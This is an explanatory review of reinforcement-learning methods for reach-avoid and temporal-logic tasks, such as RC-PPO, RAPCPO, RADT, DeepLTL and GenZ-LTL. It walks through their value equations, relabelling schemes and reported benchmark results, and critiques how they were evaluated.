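1. It starts each training run with a random budget from a range that the user sets. The policy receives the budget as an input, so one policy learns how to act with a little fuel and with a lot.
2. It makes the policy deterministic, fine-tunes the value estimates and searches for the smallest budget whose value is zero or less. For the drone, it could start with the range from 0 to 16. A budget of 8 fails, 12 works, 10 works and 9 fails, so the search closes in on 10.

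So and colleagues report that RC-PPO had total costs up to 57 per cent lower than existing methods, with comparable success rates. In one test, it had to bring a pendulum upright using a motor too weak to lift it directly. RC-PPO learned to swing the pendulum back and forth, which took longer but used much less energy. In another, a simulated quadcopter in an urban wind field first moved downwind instead of flying against the wind. It arrived sooner and used less energy, partly because it spent less time using power to stay in the air.

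The baseline methods rarely reached the target when they were rewarded only on arrival. When So and colleagues added distance-based potential shaping, the best baseline matched RC-PPO's success rate but still had higher costs. Much of RC-PPO's earlier lead in success rate therefore came from its distance information, which less easily explains its lower costs.

Some of the baselines were at a disadvantage because So and colleagues set those baselines' cost limits at a tenth, a third and all of the average cost that RC-PPO had achieved, and the two tighter limits may have been too strict. To check for bad settings, they searched a large grid of reward weights for an ordinary algorithm, and RC-PPO did better than every trade-off between cost and success in that search. They also prove that, in a simple example, no setting of the constrained or weighted method yields the optimal solution.

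### Success with a required probability

RC-PPO's theory assumes a deterministic environment. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) lets the designer set a probability p. Wherever the agent can succeed with at least that probability, it should do so at the lowest expected cost.

They make the safety margin M in the avoid set and −M elsewhere, where M is a positive constant. The target margin is −M in the target and some positive number elsewhere. Their equation is

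V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), γ × expected V(s′) } }

When V(s) is negative, the policy provably succeeds with a probability of at least −V(s)/M. Because a success can't score lower than −M and a crash scores M, a large safety margin in one outcome can no longer hide a crash in another.

The bound is weak for long tasks. At γ = 0.99, a policy that always arrives safely after 100 steps has V = −0.99¹⁰⁰ × M, so the bound certifies a success probability of only 37 per cent. It cannot certify 50 per cent for any policy that takes more than 68 steps.

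Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average of γ^T over successful runs, where T is the number of steps to the target. In the example, that brings the estimate back to 100 per cent. Their algorithm, RAPCPO, trains on the corrected estimate, which they do not claim is a certified bound. RAPCPO has to learn the average from its own successful runs, and if it estimates the average at half its true value, the estimated probability of success doubles.

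On two tasks without random dynamics, RAPCPO succeeded more often than RC-PPO with the same amount of training. Its success rate was 78.5 per cent on a navigation task, compared with 62.3 per cent for RC-PPO, and 88.7 per cent on a fixed-wing aircraft task, compared with 74.0 per cent. On two simulated legged robots with noisy actions, RAPCPO had lower costs and higher success rates than the other methods, even after Pan and colleagues gave RC-PPO twice as much training.

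The probability p worked more like a tuning setting than a specification. On a noisy hopping robot, every value from 0.1 to 0.7 gave a high success rate and a moderate cost. At p = 0 the robot barely moved, and from 0.8 upwards the cost rose sharply with little gain in success.

### An additive reward for the same task

Hsu and colleagues call the sum of rewards unsuitable for requirements such as reaching and avoiding. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, published in August, prove that a sum can express this one exactly when the task has a time limit. Their construction has three parts:

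1. They add the remaining time to the state.
2. They make the target and avoid sets absorbing, so an agent that enters either one stays there.
3. They give a reward of 1 if the agent is in the target when time runs out, and nothing at any other moment. They don't discount.

A run's total reward is 1 if the agent reaches the target before the hazard, because it then stays at the target until the end. The total is 0 if the agent hits the hazard first and gets stuck there, or if it never reaches the target. The expected total is therefore the probability of success.

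Suppose that on the row of five tiles, each move goes the wrong way one time in ten. The robot starts on tile 3 and always tries to move right. With two steps left, it succeeds only if both moves work, so the expected total is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With four steps left, it can also recover from one slip at tile 4, so the expected total rises to 0.88. A tile's value therefore depends on the time remaining, so the state has to include it.

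The faithful reward in the room with the vase uses the same principle without a time limit, so ordinary rewards can express reach-avoid tasks with or without a deadline.

The result also weakens the claim, made by both So and colleagues and Pan and colleagues, that the minimum-cost problem, where the cost is fuel, can't take the form of a constrained Markov decision process. The versions they tested maximise a reward for arriving and limit the fuel. But if the probability of success is an expected sum, a designer can instead minimise expected fuel and require the expected sum of success rewards to be at least a chosen probability p. With a fixed time limit and no discounting, this is a constrained Markov decision process. In a deterministic environment, p = 1 would require every run to succeed. Neither paper tested this version.

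A reward that arrives at most once per run may still be hard to learn from. Pan and colleagues compared their equation with a discounted additive one that gives 1 for reaching the target and 0 for hitting the hazard. Both versions included the correction for long tasks and had the same amount of training.

| Task | Success with the additive equation (%) | Success with the max-min equation (%) |
|---|---|---|
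| Two-legged runner | 43.9 | 79.9 |
| Hopping robot | 32.2 | 94.3 |
| Navigation | 45.3 | 78.2 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 47.1 | 87.6 |

The gap is large, but the max-min equation also used a target margin that varies from place to place, and the additive equation didn't. A fairer test would give the additive equation the same information through a shaping potential. In So and colleagues' experiments, this kind of shaping closed most of the gap in success.

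Hoshino and Nakahira also supplement the sparse reward with a penalty for value estimates that conflict with the differential equation governing the success probability. Their algorithm first learns from trials, then gradually adds the penalty. To calculate it, the designer has to know the system's equations of motion.

### Margins and their scales

All of these methods still require someone to define the target and the avoid set, and most also need margin functions. Multiplying a margin by ten doesn't change the sign of an exact undiscounted value, so it can't turn a safe route into an unsafe one. This is an advantage over penalty weights, although the margin's scale still affects training.

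So and colleagues set the target margin to −300 inside the target in their tests. Discounting mixes in some of the positive margin outside the target at every step, and a deep target value takes longer to cancel. For the hopping robot, the margin outside the target was

100 × √[(x − 2)² + 100(y − 1.4)²] − 40

where x and y are the horizontal and vertical positions of the robot's head. An error in height counts ten times as much as the same horizontal error. A designer chose those numbers, much as the designer of a dense reward would.

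The scale matters most when no safe route exists. At tile 1, staying put scores 4 because the robot is four tiles from the target, while driving through the hazard scores 1. The method selects the lower score, so the robot drives through the hazard.

Multiplying the safety margin by ten doesn't fully solve this. Driving through would then score 10 on arrival, but the run's overall score is its lowest, and therefore best, value, which is the 4 it had at the start. Staying put also scores 4, so the method ranks the two equally. RC-PPO has the same weakness, as So and colleagues acknowledge, because a safe failure and an unsafe one can have the same value.

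The reach-always-avoid score of Sharpless and colleagues does better because it counts the worst safety margin of the whole run. With the larger scale, driving through scores 10 and staying put scores 4, so the robot stays put, but it still drives through with the original scale. When the robot can't both reach the goal and avoid the hazard, the relative scale of the two margins works like a penalty weight.

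Pan and colleagues say they aim to maximise the probability of success in states where the agent can't reach the required probability. As in the room with the vase, that aim favours even a reckless attempt over staying put. Their training equation favours more caution. An agent that stays put forever has a value of 0, and one that either arrives or crashes on the next step has a negative value, which is better, only if it succeeds more than half the time.

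If the outcome becomes certain one step before it happens, the threshold depends on the target margin. Suppose M = 1, γ = 0.99 and the state just before an unavoidable crash has a target margin of 0.1. That state then has a value of 0.1 instead of nearly 1, and the gamble looks better than staying put once the chance of success exceeds about 9 per cent, a threshold the designer probably set unintentionally by choosing the margin.

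A designer can avoid relying on these preferences by checking the sign of the value before the agent sets out. If the value is positive, the agent can follow a separate policy that only avoids the hazard, such as the one behind V_A. This works only if the sign is correct for states from which the agent cannot safely reach the goal, and on the lunar lander the learned values had a false-success rate of 20 per cent.

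## A policy that takes the goal and the avoid regions as inputs

Each reach-avoid value function above is trained for one target and one avoid set. If someone moves the vase or buys a bigger one, the designer usually has to write new margins and train again. The Reach-Avoid Decision Transformer (RADT) takes the goal and the avoid regions as inputs, so a user can change them for every run. In *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, Li and Zitnik (2025) trained it on recordings of random behaviour, without a reward or cost function.

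### Five properties and two objections

Li and Zitnik list five properties that a method for reach-avoid tasks should have:

1. It learns only from existing recordings, which is called offline reinforcement learning.
2. It learns good behaviour from poor recordings, including trajectories that miss the goal or cross an avoid region.
3. It accepts any goal at run time without further training.
4. It accepts any number of avoid regions, of any size and in any place, also without further training.
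5. It needs no hand-designed reward or cost function.

They found no earlier method with all five, but they concede that many tasks don't need them all. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, have plenty of good recordings.

The fifth property is based on two objections. One is the common objection that reward shaping is brittle, requires expertise and handles conflicts badly. The four works cited for it are an audit of driving rewards by Knox and colleagues, a paper on specifying objectives that Knox co-wrote, a review by Abouelazm and colleagues, and the 2024 curriculum paper by Freitag and colleagues. They are good evidence that people struggle to design rewards, but weaker evidence that doing without a reward works better.

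The other objection is to constrained methods, which count a policy's success at reaching the goal only if it meets the avoidance condition. That priority suits a car near pedestrians, but it is too strict for a driver who would rather avoid roadworks but will drive through them if there is no other way. Li and Zitnik therefore score reaching and avoiding separately. They call one method better than another only if it is clearly better on one score and not significantly worse on the other.

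### Every trajectory reaches somewhere

A goal-conditioned policy takes the desired goal as an input. It can learn from failures by *hindsight relabelling*. Suppose a robot sets out for its dock but ends up in the kitchen. The training system changes the recorded goal to "kitchen" and uses the recording as an example of a successful trip. In Weihing and Eivazi's benchmark, a random policy almost never reached the small target, but relabelling turns every random trajectory into a success by setting its goal to the place where it ended.

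A policy can learn to head towards a goal by imitating random behaviour that happened to end there. Suppose a robot steps left or right at random along a row of tiles, and the goal is one tile to the right of the start. If a recording that ends at the goal has one step, that step was to the right. If it has three, two of them were to the right, so the first step was to the right in two thirds of these recordings. A policy that copies the most common first step will therefore head towards the goal.

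The evidence gets weaker as recordings get longer. After 21 steps, the first step was to the right in only 11 of 21 cases, or 52 per cent. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) prove a general version of this in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*. If the recorded behaviour depends only on the current state, a later state never provides more information about the present action than an earlier one, and it provides less when different beginnings lead to the same end. For example, a robot can put three objects in their places in six different orders, and the final arrangement doesn't show which object it moved first.

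Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training on distant goals harms a policy. They used a perfect planner to give each policy a series of nearby goals, so the task stayed equally hard, and varied only how distant the goals had been during training. Policies that learned by imitation became much worse at reaching even nearby goals when they had trained on distant ones. Policies that also learned from a reward for reaching the goal declined much less. As a partial remedy, the researchers trained a second policy on nearby goals only, then trained the main policy to respond to small changes in its current state as the second policy did. This improved results across a set of 16 tasks.

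RADT learns by imitation and uses the last state of each trajectory as the goal, so it may have the same weakness. It showed no sign of it in the arm test, where it reached nearly every goal in runs of at most 50 steps. But Li and Zitnik deliberately left out tasks that require long plans.

### Actions as the next item in a sequence

A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. A decision transformer applies this to a trajectory: it reads the states and actions so far and predicts the next action. RADT uses the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and reads a prompt before the trajectory begins. The prompt contains:

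- a success label, which is 1 if the trajectory stays outside every avoid region and 0 if it enters one;
- a marker that introduces the avoid regions;
- the avoid regions, one item for each;
- a marker that introduces the goal;
- the goal state;
- a marker that ends the prompt.

Each avoid region is a box, written as the lowest values of all the state variables followed by the highest values. On a flat floor, [0.7, 0.3, 1.7, 1.3] is the square from 0.7 to 1.7 in one direction and from 0.3 to 1.3 in the other. Adding a region makes the prompt one item longer, which a transformer can handle. After training, the user supplies the boxes and the goal, and the success label is always 1.

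### One trajectory, relabelled twice

The arm and maze recordings come from environments that already had avoid regions, but the random policy ignored them. The training system sets those regions aside and invents new ones for each trajectory. Take a random trajectory that visits the points

(0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2)

The relabelling goes as follows:

1. The last point, (2, 2), becomes the goal.
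2. The system draws a box at random, say a square of width 1 centred on (0, 2). None of the five points lies inside it, so the trajectory gets the label 1.
3. The system copies the trajectory and draws new boxes until the copy gets the opposite label. A square centred on (3, 0) contains none of the points either, so the system discards it. The next one, centred on (1.2, 0.8), contains (1, 1), and the copy gets the label 0.
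4. Both versions go into the training set. One is an example of reaching (2, 2) while avoiding a box, and the other is an example of reaching (2, 2) through a box.

If the trajectory had entered the first box, the system would have drawn boxes for the copy until it found one that the trajectory missed. Either way, the two versions contain the same states and actions and differ only in the box and the label. The robot's movements show one way around the box it missed, even though it was not trying to avoid anything.

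When the label is 1, RADT imitates trajectories that ended at the goal and happened to miss the boxes. For continuous movements, it minimises the squared difference between its predicted action and the recorded one, so its best prediction is the average of the recorded actions. If half the trajectories passed a box on the left and half on the right, the average action would lead into the box. RADT also takes the earlier steps of the current run as input, which may help it stay on one side once it has begun to turn.

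During training, RADT also predicts at every step whether the agent is inside a box, which adds a second term to the training error. Li and Zitnik tried weights from 0.1 to 10 for this term and chose 1. At weights of 5 and 10, RADT became much worse at both reaching the goal and avoiding the avoid regions.

They tested the method's parts by removing them one at a time in the arm task. The cost is the average share of steps the arm spends inside the box.

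| Version of RADT | Cost |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.049 |
| Boxes from the original environment instead of invented ones | 0.372 |
| Box positions given, but not their sizes | 0.464 |
| No success label, trained only on trajectories that avoid the box | 0.614 |
| No success label, trained on all trajectories | 0.629 |

The 0.614 is surprising because, in principle, training only on the examples that avoid the box should produce the same policy. Those are exactly the examples with the label 1, and RADT always runs with that label. The difference must therefore come from how the network learns. One possible reason is that if no training example enters a box, the network can correctly predict "outside" at every step without learning where the boxes are.

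### Rivals that need retraining

Li and Zitnik compared RADT with three other methods that learn from recordings. Weighted Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning (WGCSL) takes a goal but does not explicitly account for avoid regions. Recovery-based Supervised Learning (RbSL) and AM-Lag take the centre of each avoid region as part of the state. AM-Lag adds Lagrangian training to Actionable Models, an earlier goal-conditioned method.

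In the maze, the agent's position and velocity take four numbers and each region's centre takes two more, so the state has 10 numbers with three regions and 14 with five. A network built for 10 inputs can't accept 14, so adding a region means training again. Changing a region's size also means training again, because the size appears only in the cost function. If an avoid region doubles in width, the agent receives the same centre and still avoids the old, smaller box.

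Some of this retraining comes from how earlier researchers set up the methods. A designer could avoid it by reserving spare inputs for extra regions and adding each region's width to the state. The closest test of this idea is a navigation task in which the number, position, shape and size of the regions all varied and every method trained on that variation. RADT reached 99 per cent of its goals with a cost of 0.021, AM-Lag reached all of them with a cost of 0.038, and RbSL reached 41 per cent with a cost of 0.051. RADT's advantage therefore seems to go beyond avoiding retraining, although this is only one task.

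### A robot arm and larger boxes

In the first of the three main tests, a simulated Fetch arm must reach a random point while avoiding a randomly placed box that it can physically pass through. In the original RbSL experiments the boxes were solid, so any recorded trajectory that reached its goal must have gone around them. Li and Zitnik made them passable to test whether a method could learn avoidance from recordings of an arm that made no attempt to avoid the boxes.

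RADT trained on two million random steps, with invented boxes up to 0.16 wide, and was then tested on larger ones without further training. The other methods were retrained for each width. The results are averages over three training runs, with 60 test runs per evaluation.

| Box width | RADT: cost | RADT: reached goal (%) | AM-Lag: cost | AM-Lag: reached goal (%) | RbSL: cost | WGCSL: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
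| 0.16 | 0.049 | 98.9 | 0.011 | 95.0 | 0.362 | 0.462 |
| 0.18 | 0.107 | 97.8 | 0.110 | 95.0 | 0.484 | 0.513 |
| 0.20 | 0.164 | 98.3 | 0.255 | 95.5 | 0.571 | 0.588 |
| 0.22 | 0.247 | 98.9 | 0.387 | 94.4 | 0.640 | 0.699 |
| 0.24 | 0.409 | 100 | 0.457 | 96.4 | 0.701 | 0.729 |

At a width of 0.20, RADT's cost was 0.164, compared with 0.255 for AM-Lag, the best of the retrained methods. This is the 35.7 per cent reduction reported in the paper's abstract. At 0.16, the width RADT was trained on, AM-Lag's cost was much lower, at 0.011 compared with 0.049 for RADT.

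AM-Lag's cost rose tenfold between box widths of 0.16 and 0.18, even though it trained on each size. A slightly wider box is unlikely to be ten times as hard to avoid, so AM-Lag may have trained badly on the larger boxes. RADT's cost also rose steeply. At a width of 0.24, the arm spent 41 per cent of its steps inside the avoid region, which is better than any of the retrained methods but still unsafe.

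Li and Zitnik divide the number of steps spent in an avoid region by the length of the run, because an agent that rushes straight through a region spends few steps there in total. But this also lowers the cost of an agent that wastes time elsewhere. Five steps in the box give a cost of 0.2 in a run of 25 steps, but only 0.1 in a run of 50.

### A maze with more regions

In the second test, a point moves through a U-shaped maze with solid walls and randomly placed circular avoid regions that it can enter. One version of RADT was trained and tested with a single region, and another was trained with three regions and tested with up to 20. The other methods were retrained for each number of regions.

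| Regions | RADT: cost | RADT: reached goal (%) | AM-Lag: cost | AM-Lag: reached goal (%) | WGCSL: cost | WGCSL: reached goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 92.8 | 0.025 | 89.3 | 0.031 | 82.0 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 86.8 | 0.045 | 64.5 | 0.069 | 84.2 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 85.3 | 0.101 | 76.0 | 0.103 | 80.7 |
| 7 | 0.127 | 83.2 | 0.127 | 77.7 | 0.145 | 82.5 |
| 10 | 0.163 | 92.3 | 0.162 | 82.0 | – | – |
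| 20 | 0.293 | 91.2 | 0.244 | 79.0 | – | – |

RADT's cost rose from 0.015 with one avoid region to 0.127 with seven, level with AM-Lag's. Some increase is unavoidable because more regions cover more of the maze. It is impressive that RADT, trained with three regions, matched the retrained AM-Lag's cost with ten. With more than ten, AM-Lag had the lower cost. RADT reached its goal more often than AM-Lag at every number of regions tested. In two larger mazes with dead ends, RADT again reached more goals, at a similar cost.

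RADT compares less favorably with WGCSL, a method that doesn't explicitly account for avoid regions. RADT's cost was half of WGCSL's with one region, but only about an eighth lower with seven. The corridors may leave little room to steer around so many regions.

RbSL's results raise doubts about how well the retrained methods learned. It reached 17.5 per cent of its goals with three regions, 76.8 per cent with four, 5.3 per cent with five, 75.5 per cent with six and 0.2 per cent with seven. The maze's difficulty can't explain these swings, so training probably failed in some of these settings.

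An agent that spends only 13 per cent of its time in avoid regions can still enter one in most of its runs, so the average share of time inside is the wrong measure for a hazard that the agent must never touch. Li and Zitnik therefore repeated the test, this time ending a run and counting it as a failure as soon as the agent entered an avoid region. RADT failed in 10 per cent of runs with one region, 34 per cent with three and 59 per cent with seven. AM-Lag failed in 11, 34 and 56 per cent.

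### Cell reprogramming

The third test simulates the network of genes that controls early heart development in mice. Each of 15 genes is on or off, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible states. An action flips one gene. The simulator then picks genes at random ten times and updates each according to the network's rules, so the same action can have different results. The goal is the on/off pattern of the first heart field, a group of cells that forms part of the heart.

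RADT learned from 60,000 random steps. Li and Zitnik first ran it 200 times without an avoid region and noted which intermediate state it visited most often. They then ran it another 200 times with that state in the prompt as something to avoid. It always reached the goal, and what happened to the state depended on where the cell started:

- **An avoidable state.** Without the prompt, every run passed through it. With the prompt, none did, and the cell took a longer route through two other states.
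- **A state that chance could produce.** RADT visited it less often but could not rule it out.
- **An unavoidable state.** Every run still passed through it, but the cell left after three steps instead of five.

In the last case's worked example, the cell starts in the unavoidable state, so no policy could have avoided it. The prompt did make the cell leave sooner, which shows that RADT hadn't found the fastest way out without it. That is unsurprising for a model that imitates random behaviour.

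The test provides little evidence about medical safety. The researchers chose the states because RADT visited them often, and none was known to cause tumours. In training, they drew the states to avoid from the eight most common in the recordings. A dangerous state might be rare, and the recordings would then contain few examples of how to avoid it.

Discrete versions of AM-Lag and RbSL did badly here, but Li and Zitnik acknowledge that their simple conversions don't represent those methods fairly.

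### A conflict that the user never ranked

A user might put an avoid region across the only route to the goal. In the earlier row of five tiles, for example, the robot starts on tile 1, the goal is tile 5 and the hazard is tile 2. Every recorded trajectory from tile 1 to tile 5 crosses tile 2, so every one has the label 0. A prompt that combines this goal and hazard with the label 1 describes a trajectory that can't appear in the training data. The same is true if the goal lies inside an avoid region.

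The training data also contain no examples of an agent declining a dangerous trip. If the robot stays on tile 1, relabelling makes tile 1 the goal, so standing still always counts as reaching the goal. When no safe route exists, RADT therefore has to extrapolate, and the user can't tell this from its output.

The results suggest that the arm usually keeps moving towards the goal. At the largest box size, it reached every goal but spent 41 per cent of its steps inside the box. Many of those boxes could probably have been avoided, so this shows how the arm tends to behave in difficult layouts more than how it behaves when it can't avoid the box.

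This tendency depends on choices the user may know nothing about, such as the training data. When Li and Zitnik replaced 30 per cent of the random recordings with expert demonstrations, the arm spent less time in the largest box, but its success rate fell from 100 to 79 per cent. They suggest that the experts stayed far from obstacles, which left RADT too little time to reach the goal.

The shape used to describe each avoid region also matters. In the maze, the agent was normally given a square drawn around each circular region. When it was given the exact circles instead, it reached the goal more often (91 per cent of the time rather than 87, with three regions), and its cost rose very slightly. A user who wants more caution can therefore draw a larger box, but has to guess how much larger, much as a reward designer has to guess the size of a penalty.

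A third choice, made at the end of training, is which version of the network to keep. Li and Zitnik saved 100 versions, tested each one and kept the one with the lowest cost among those whose success rate was within five percentage points of the best. If the best version reached 99 per cent of its goals, one that reached 95 per cent at a cost of 0.05 would qualify, but one that reached 93 per cent and never entered an avoid region would not. The rule prevents the researchers from choosing a policy that stays safe by not moving, but it also ranks reaching the goal above avoiding hazards, when the method was supposed to leave the two objectives unranked.

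These hidden preferences may be acceptable for roadworks, but for the vase they are worse than an explicit penalty, which the designer can at least read and change.

### What replaces the reward

RADT removes one of the hardest parts of reward design, since nobody has to decide how to weigh a step in the avoid region against progress toward the goal. The claim that it needs no cost function is less convincing, because the designer still needs a test for whether a state is forbidden. To assign the success label, the training system checks whether any recorded state lies inside a box that marks an avoid region. The cost function that the researchers use to evaluate RADT makes the same check.

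The designer also has to make several other choices:

- **State variables.** The user can only forbid what the state describes. If the state records the position of the arm's tip but not its elbow, no box can protect the vase from the elbow.
- **Where to invent regions.** For the arm, the researchers placed boxes in the hollows of each trajectory, so that the arm seemed to bend around them, and this improved the results. In the maze they left out the walls, and for cells they used the eight most common states.
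- **Training settings.** These include the largest invented box, the weight on predicting whether the agent is inside a box and the extra attention that the network gives to the prompt.
- **How to choose the final version.** The researchers ran every saved version in the simulator and measured its cost and success. A hospital with only recordings of past treatments couldn't do this, so it would need another way to choose.

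The recordings also have to cover the relevant states. Random movement covers them for a short reach or a small maze, but Li and Zitnik left out harder versions of the arm and maze tasks because methods of all kinds struggle to reach the goal when learning from random data. Random data would also be dangerous to collect near a real hazard. RADT avoids this danger by learning from imaginary boxes in places where nothing bad happened. This works if a real hazard is simply a place to stay out of, but it won't teach the agent how a person reacts to an approaching car.

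A designer could also use an automatic sparse reward, 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for entering a box, with the same relabelled data. Li and Zitnik concede that such rewards are easy to write for simple tasks, but argue that methods with sparse rewards learn nothing until a success occurs, while imitation can learn from every step. That is plausible, but they didn't test imitation against such a reward. Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that a reward for reaching the goal can make a policy more reliable when training goals are distant.

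RADT takes about 10 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 2 hours or less for the other methods, so it saves computing time once a user needs more than about five different configurations. RADT is flexible but does not guarantee safe behaviour, because the success label only steers the network towards it.

### A separate policy for safety

Another approach keeps the goal-conditioned policy and adds a second policy that can overrule it. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, first train a safety policy in simulation, without any goals. A goal-conditioned policy then learns by exploring, also with hindsight relabelling, while the system watches the risk:

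1. Both policies propose an action.
2. The system estimates how likely the safety policy is to avoid failure after each action. It can base this estimate on the worst outcomes only, such as the worst 10 per cent.
3. If the risk rises above one threshold, the safety policy takes control. The goal-conditioned policy gets control back when the risk of its own action falls below another threshold.

The researchers tested their agent on a simulated drone and a cart that balances a pole. In both systems, doing nothing leads to failure, and from some states failure is already unavoidable, as it is for the robot that has driven off a shelf. They report that the agent covered much of the goal space with very few mistakes. They offer no theoretical guarantee, because one would require strong assumptions about the environment and a nearly perfect safety policy.

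When the estimated risk is too high, this method explicitly postpones the goal in favor of safety. But the designer has to supply much of what RADT is meant to eliminate, including a function that measures how close the system is to failure, a reward for returning to a stable state and the two thresholds. The safety objective also has two parts, and the researchers fixed the weight between them at 100 because adjusting it automatically made training too unstable.

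The user can change the goal from run to run but not the hazards, because the safety policy only protects against failures it was trained to avoid. To protect a new vase, the designer would have to add it to the failure function and retrain the safety policy.

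## Policies that take temporal-logic instructions

RADT's prompt holds one goal and a list of boxes that stay forbidden for the whole run. Many instructions don't fit that form, such as telling a delivery robot to visit room A, then room B, and never enter room C. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for such instructions, and researchers have trained policies that can follow LTL formulas that were not used in training.

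### From a sentence to an automaton

LTL formulas are about *atomic propositions*, simple statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in A". The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". Three more operators deal with time:

- **F p** ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later moment.
- **G p** ("always"): p is true now and at every later moment.
- **p U q** ("until"): q becomes true at some moment, and p is true at every moment before that.

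The robot's instruction becomes

F(A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬C

The first part requires the robot to be in A at some moment and in B at that moment or later. The second part requires the robot never to be in C.

The reach-avoid task from the earlier sections is a short LTL formula, ¬hazard U goal. LTL can also express a choice between goals, such as F A ∨ F B, and endless patrols, such as GF A ∧ GF B, which requires the robot to keep returning to both rooms.

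A robot in the corridor can't tell from its position whether it has already been to A, so it needs a memory. An *automaton* provides one. It is a machine with a finite number of states that changes state when certain propositions become true. If the rooms don't overlap, this one matches the instruction:

| State | Meaning | If the robot enters A | If it enters B | If it enters C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
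| 0 | A not yet visited | go to 1 | stay | fail |
| 1 | A visited | stay | go to 2 | fail |
| 2 | A visited, then B | stay | stay | fail |

The automaton cannot leave the failed state. State 2 is the *accepting* state, and the robot satisfies the formula if the automaton gets there and never leaves. More generally, a Büchi automaton, the type used for LTL, accepts an endless run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. This condition also covers patrols, which have no final step.

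### DeepLTL and sequences of subgoals

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, use the automaton to break a new formula into pieces that a trained policy can handle:

1. A standard algorithm builds the automaton.
2. A search lists the paths from the current automaton state to a cycle that contains an accepting state.
3. The system turns each path into a reach-avoid sequence. Each step of the sequence has a set of propositions to make true and a set to keep false.
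4. A value network estimates how well the policy would do on each sequence from where the robot is now, and the system picks the best one.
5. The policy receives the whole sequence as an input and acts until the automaton changes state. Then the system chooses again.

For the delivery robot, the sequence is "reach A, avoid C", then "reach B, avoid C", then "stay out of C". The last step never ends, so the system repeats it a fixed number of times.

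The policy receives the whole sequence because the best way to do the first step can depend on the second. If the building has two rooms of type A, the nearer one may be far from B.

The policy trains on random reach-avoid sequences, short ones first, rather than on formulas. A run ends with a reward of 1 if the policy completes the sequence or −1 if it makes a forbidden proposition true. The reward is 0 at every other step.

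Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL in three simulated environments. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each on two random squares. In ZoneEnv, a robot with a distance sensor drives among eight randomly placed circular zones in four colours. FlatWorld has overlapping coloured regions. On 16 unseen formulas, DeepLTL succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of LetterWorld runs, 90 to 98 per cent in ZoneEnv and 86 to 100 per cent in FlatWorld.

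A long formula can be easier to satisfy than a short one. DeepLTL succeeded 98 per cent of the time on a formula whose automaton has 656 states, but only 82 per cent of the time on one that required it to avoid five letters until it reached a sixth, and then reach a seventh. The five letters block ten of the 49 squares, so the difficulty in the second task is finding a way through.

Another test checked whether the system considers safety when it chooses between alternatives. The robot could go to a green or a yellow zone first, but blue zones made green the dangerous choice. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6 per cent of runs, compared with 9.2 per cent for GCRL-LTL, an earlier method that ignores prohibitions when it chooses its route through the automaton. Jackermeier and Abate designed the layout to expose this weakness, so the gap is weak evidence of how the methods compare on ordinary layouts.

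### One subgoal at a time

In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) present GenZ-LTL, a method that gives the policy only the current subgoal. They argue that the policy doesn't need to see the whole sequence. Long formulas produce sequences longer than any in training, whereas a single reach-avoid subgoal always has the same form.

GenZ-LTL also trains the policy under a constraint on the worst moment of the run, rather than subtracting reward for a violation. The constraint is related to the reach-avoid values described earlier, and a Lagrange multiplier that varies from state to state enforces it. Where a violation is unavoidable, the stated objective is to minimize the violation and disregard the goal.

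The third change simplifies what the policy observes. In ZoneEnv, the robot has a separate set of distance readings for each colour. If the subgoal is to reach blue while avoiding green and yellow, GenZ-LTL gives the policy the blue readings as "reach" and merges the other two sets as "avoid", keeping the shorter distance in each direction. Because these inputs don't identify the colours, the policy could handle ten colours after training on fewer, with a success rate of 93 per cent and a violation rate of 2 per cent.

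Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on 16 unseen formulas, half from the DeepLTL tests and half more complex. The table gives percentages averaged over four formulas. The remaining runs neither succeeded nor broke a rule.

| Formulas | DeepLTL: success | DeepLTL: violation | GenZ-LTL: success | GenZ-LTL: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, from the DeepLTL tests | 87 | 0 | 98 | 0 |
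| LetterWorld, more complex | 76 | 1 | 95 | 0 |
| ZoneEnv, from the DeepLTL tests | 91 | 4 | 99 | 1 |
| ZoneEnv, more complex | 87 | 3 | 98 | 1 |

DeepLTL's 87 per cent in the first row is well below the 97 to 100 per cent that Jackermeier and Abate reported for the same four formulas. One difference is that Jackermeier and Abate sampled actions from the policy's probabilities in LetterWorld, while Guo and colleagues always used the most probable action. Guo and colleagues found that sampling raised both DeepLTL's success rate and its violation rate. The ZoneEnv figures in the two papers agree closely.

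The gap in safety is much wider on endless tasks. In one test, the robot had to patrol blue and green zones and stay out of yellow and magenta ones for ten times as long as a training run. It entered a forbidden zone in 39 per cent of runs with DeepLTL and 7 per cent with GenZ-LTL.

### What a short-sighted policy misses

Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, tested the weakness of handling one subgoal at a time. They changed ZoneEnv so that all the green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. A robot that must visit green later has to avoid purple zones until then, but a policy that receives only its current subgoal has no information about the later visit.

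On three tasks that required such planning, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49 to 65 per cent of runs, DeepLTL in 78 to 89 per cent, and the new method, StructLTL, in 92 to 94 per cent. StructLTL also gives the policy the whole sequence, but writes each step as a compact logical formula instead of a list of every acceptable combination of propositions. On the other five tasks of this kind in the same environment, GenZ-LTL did about as well as StructLTL and finished in fewer steps.

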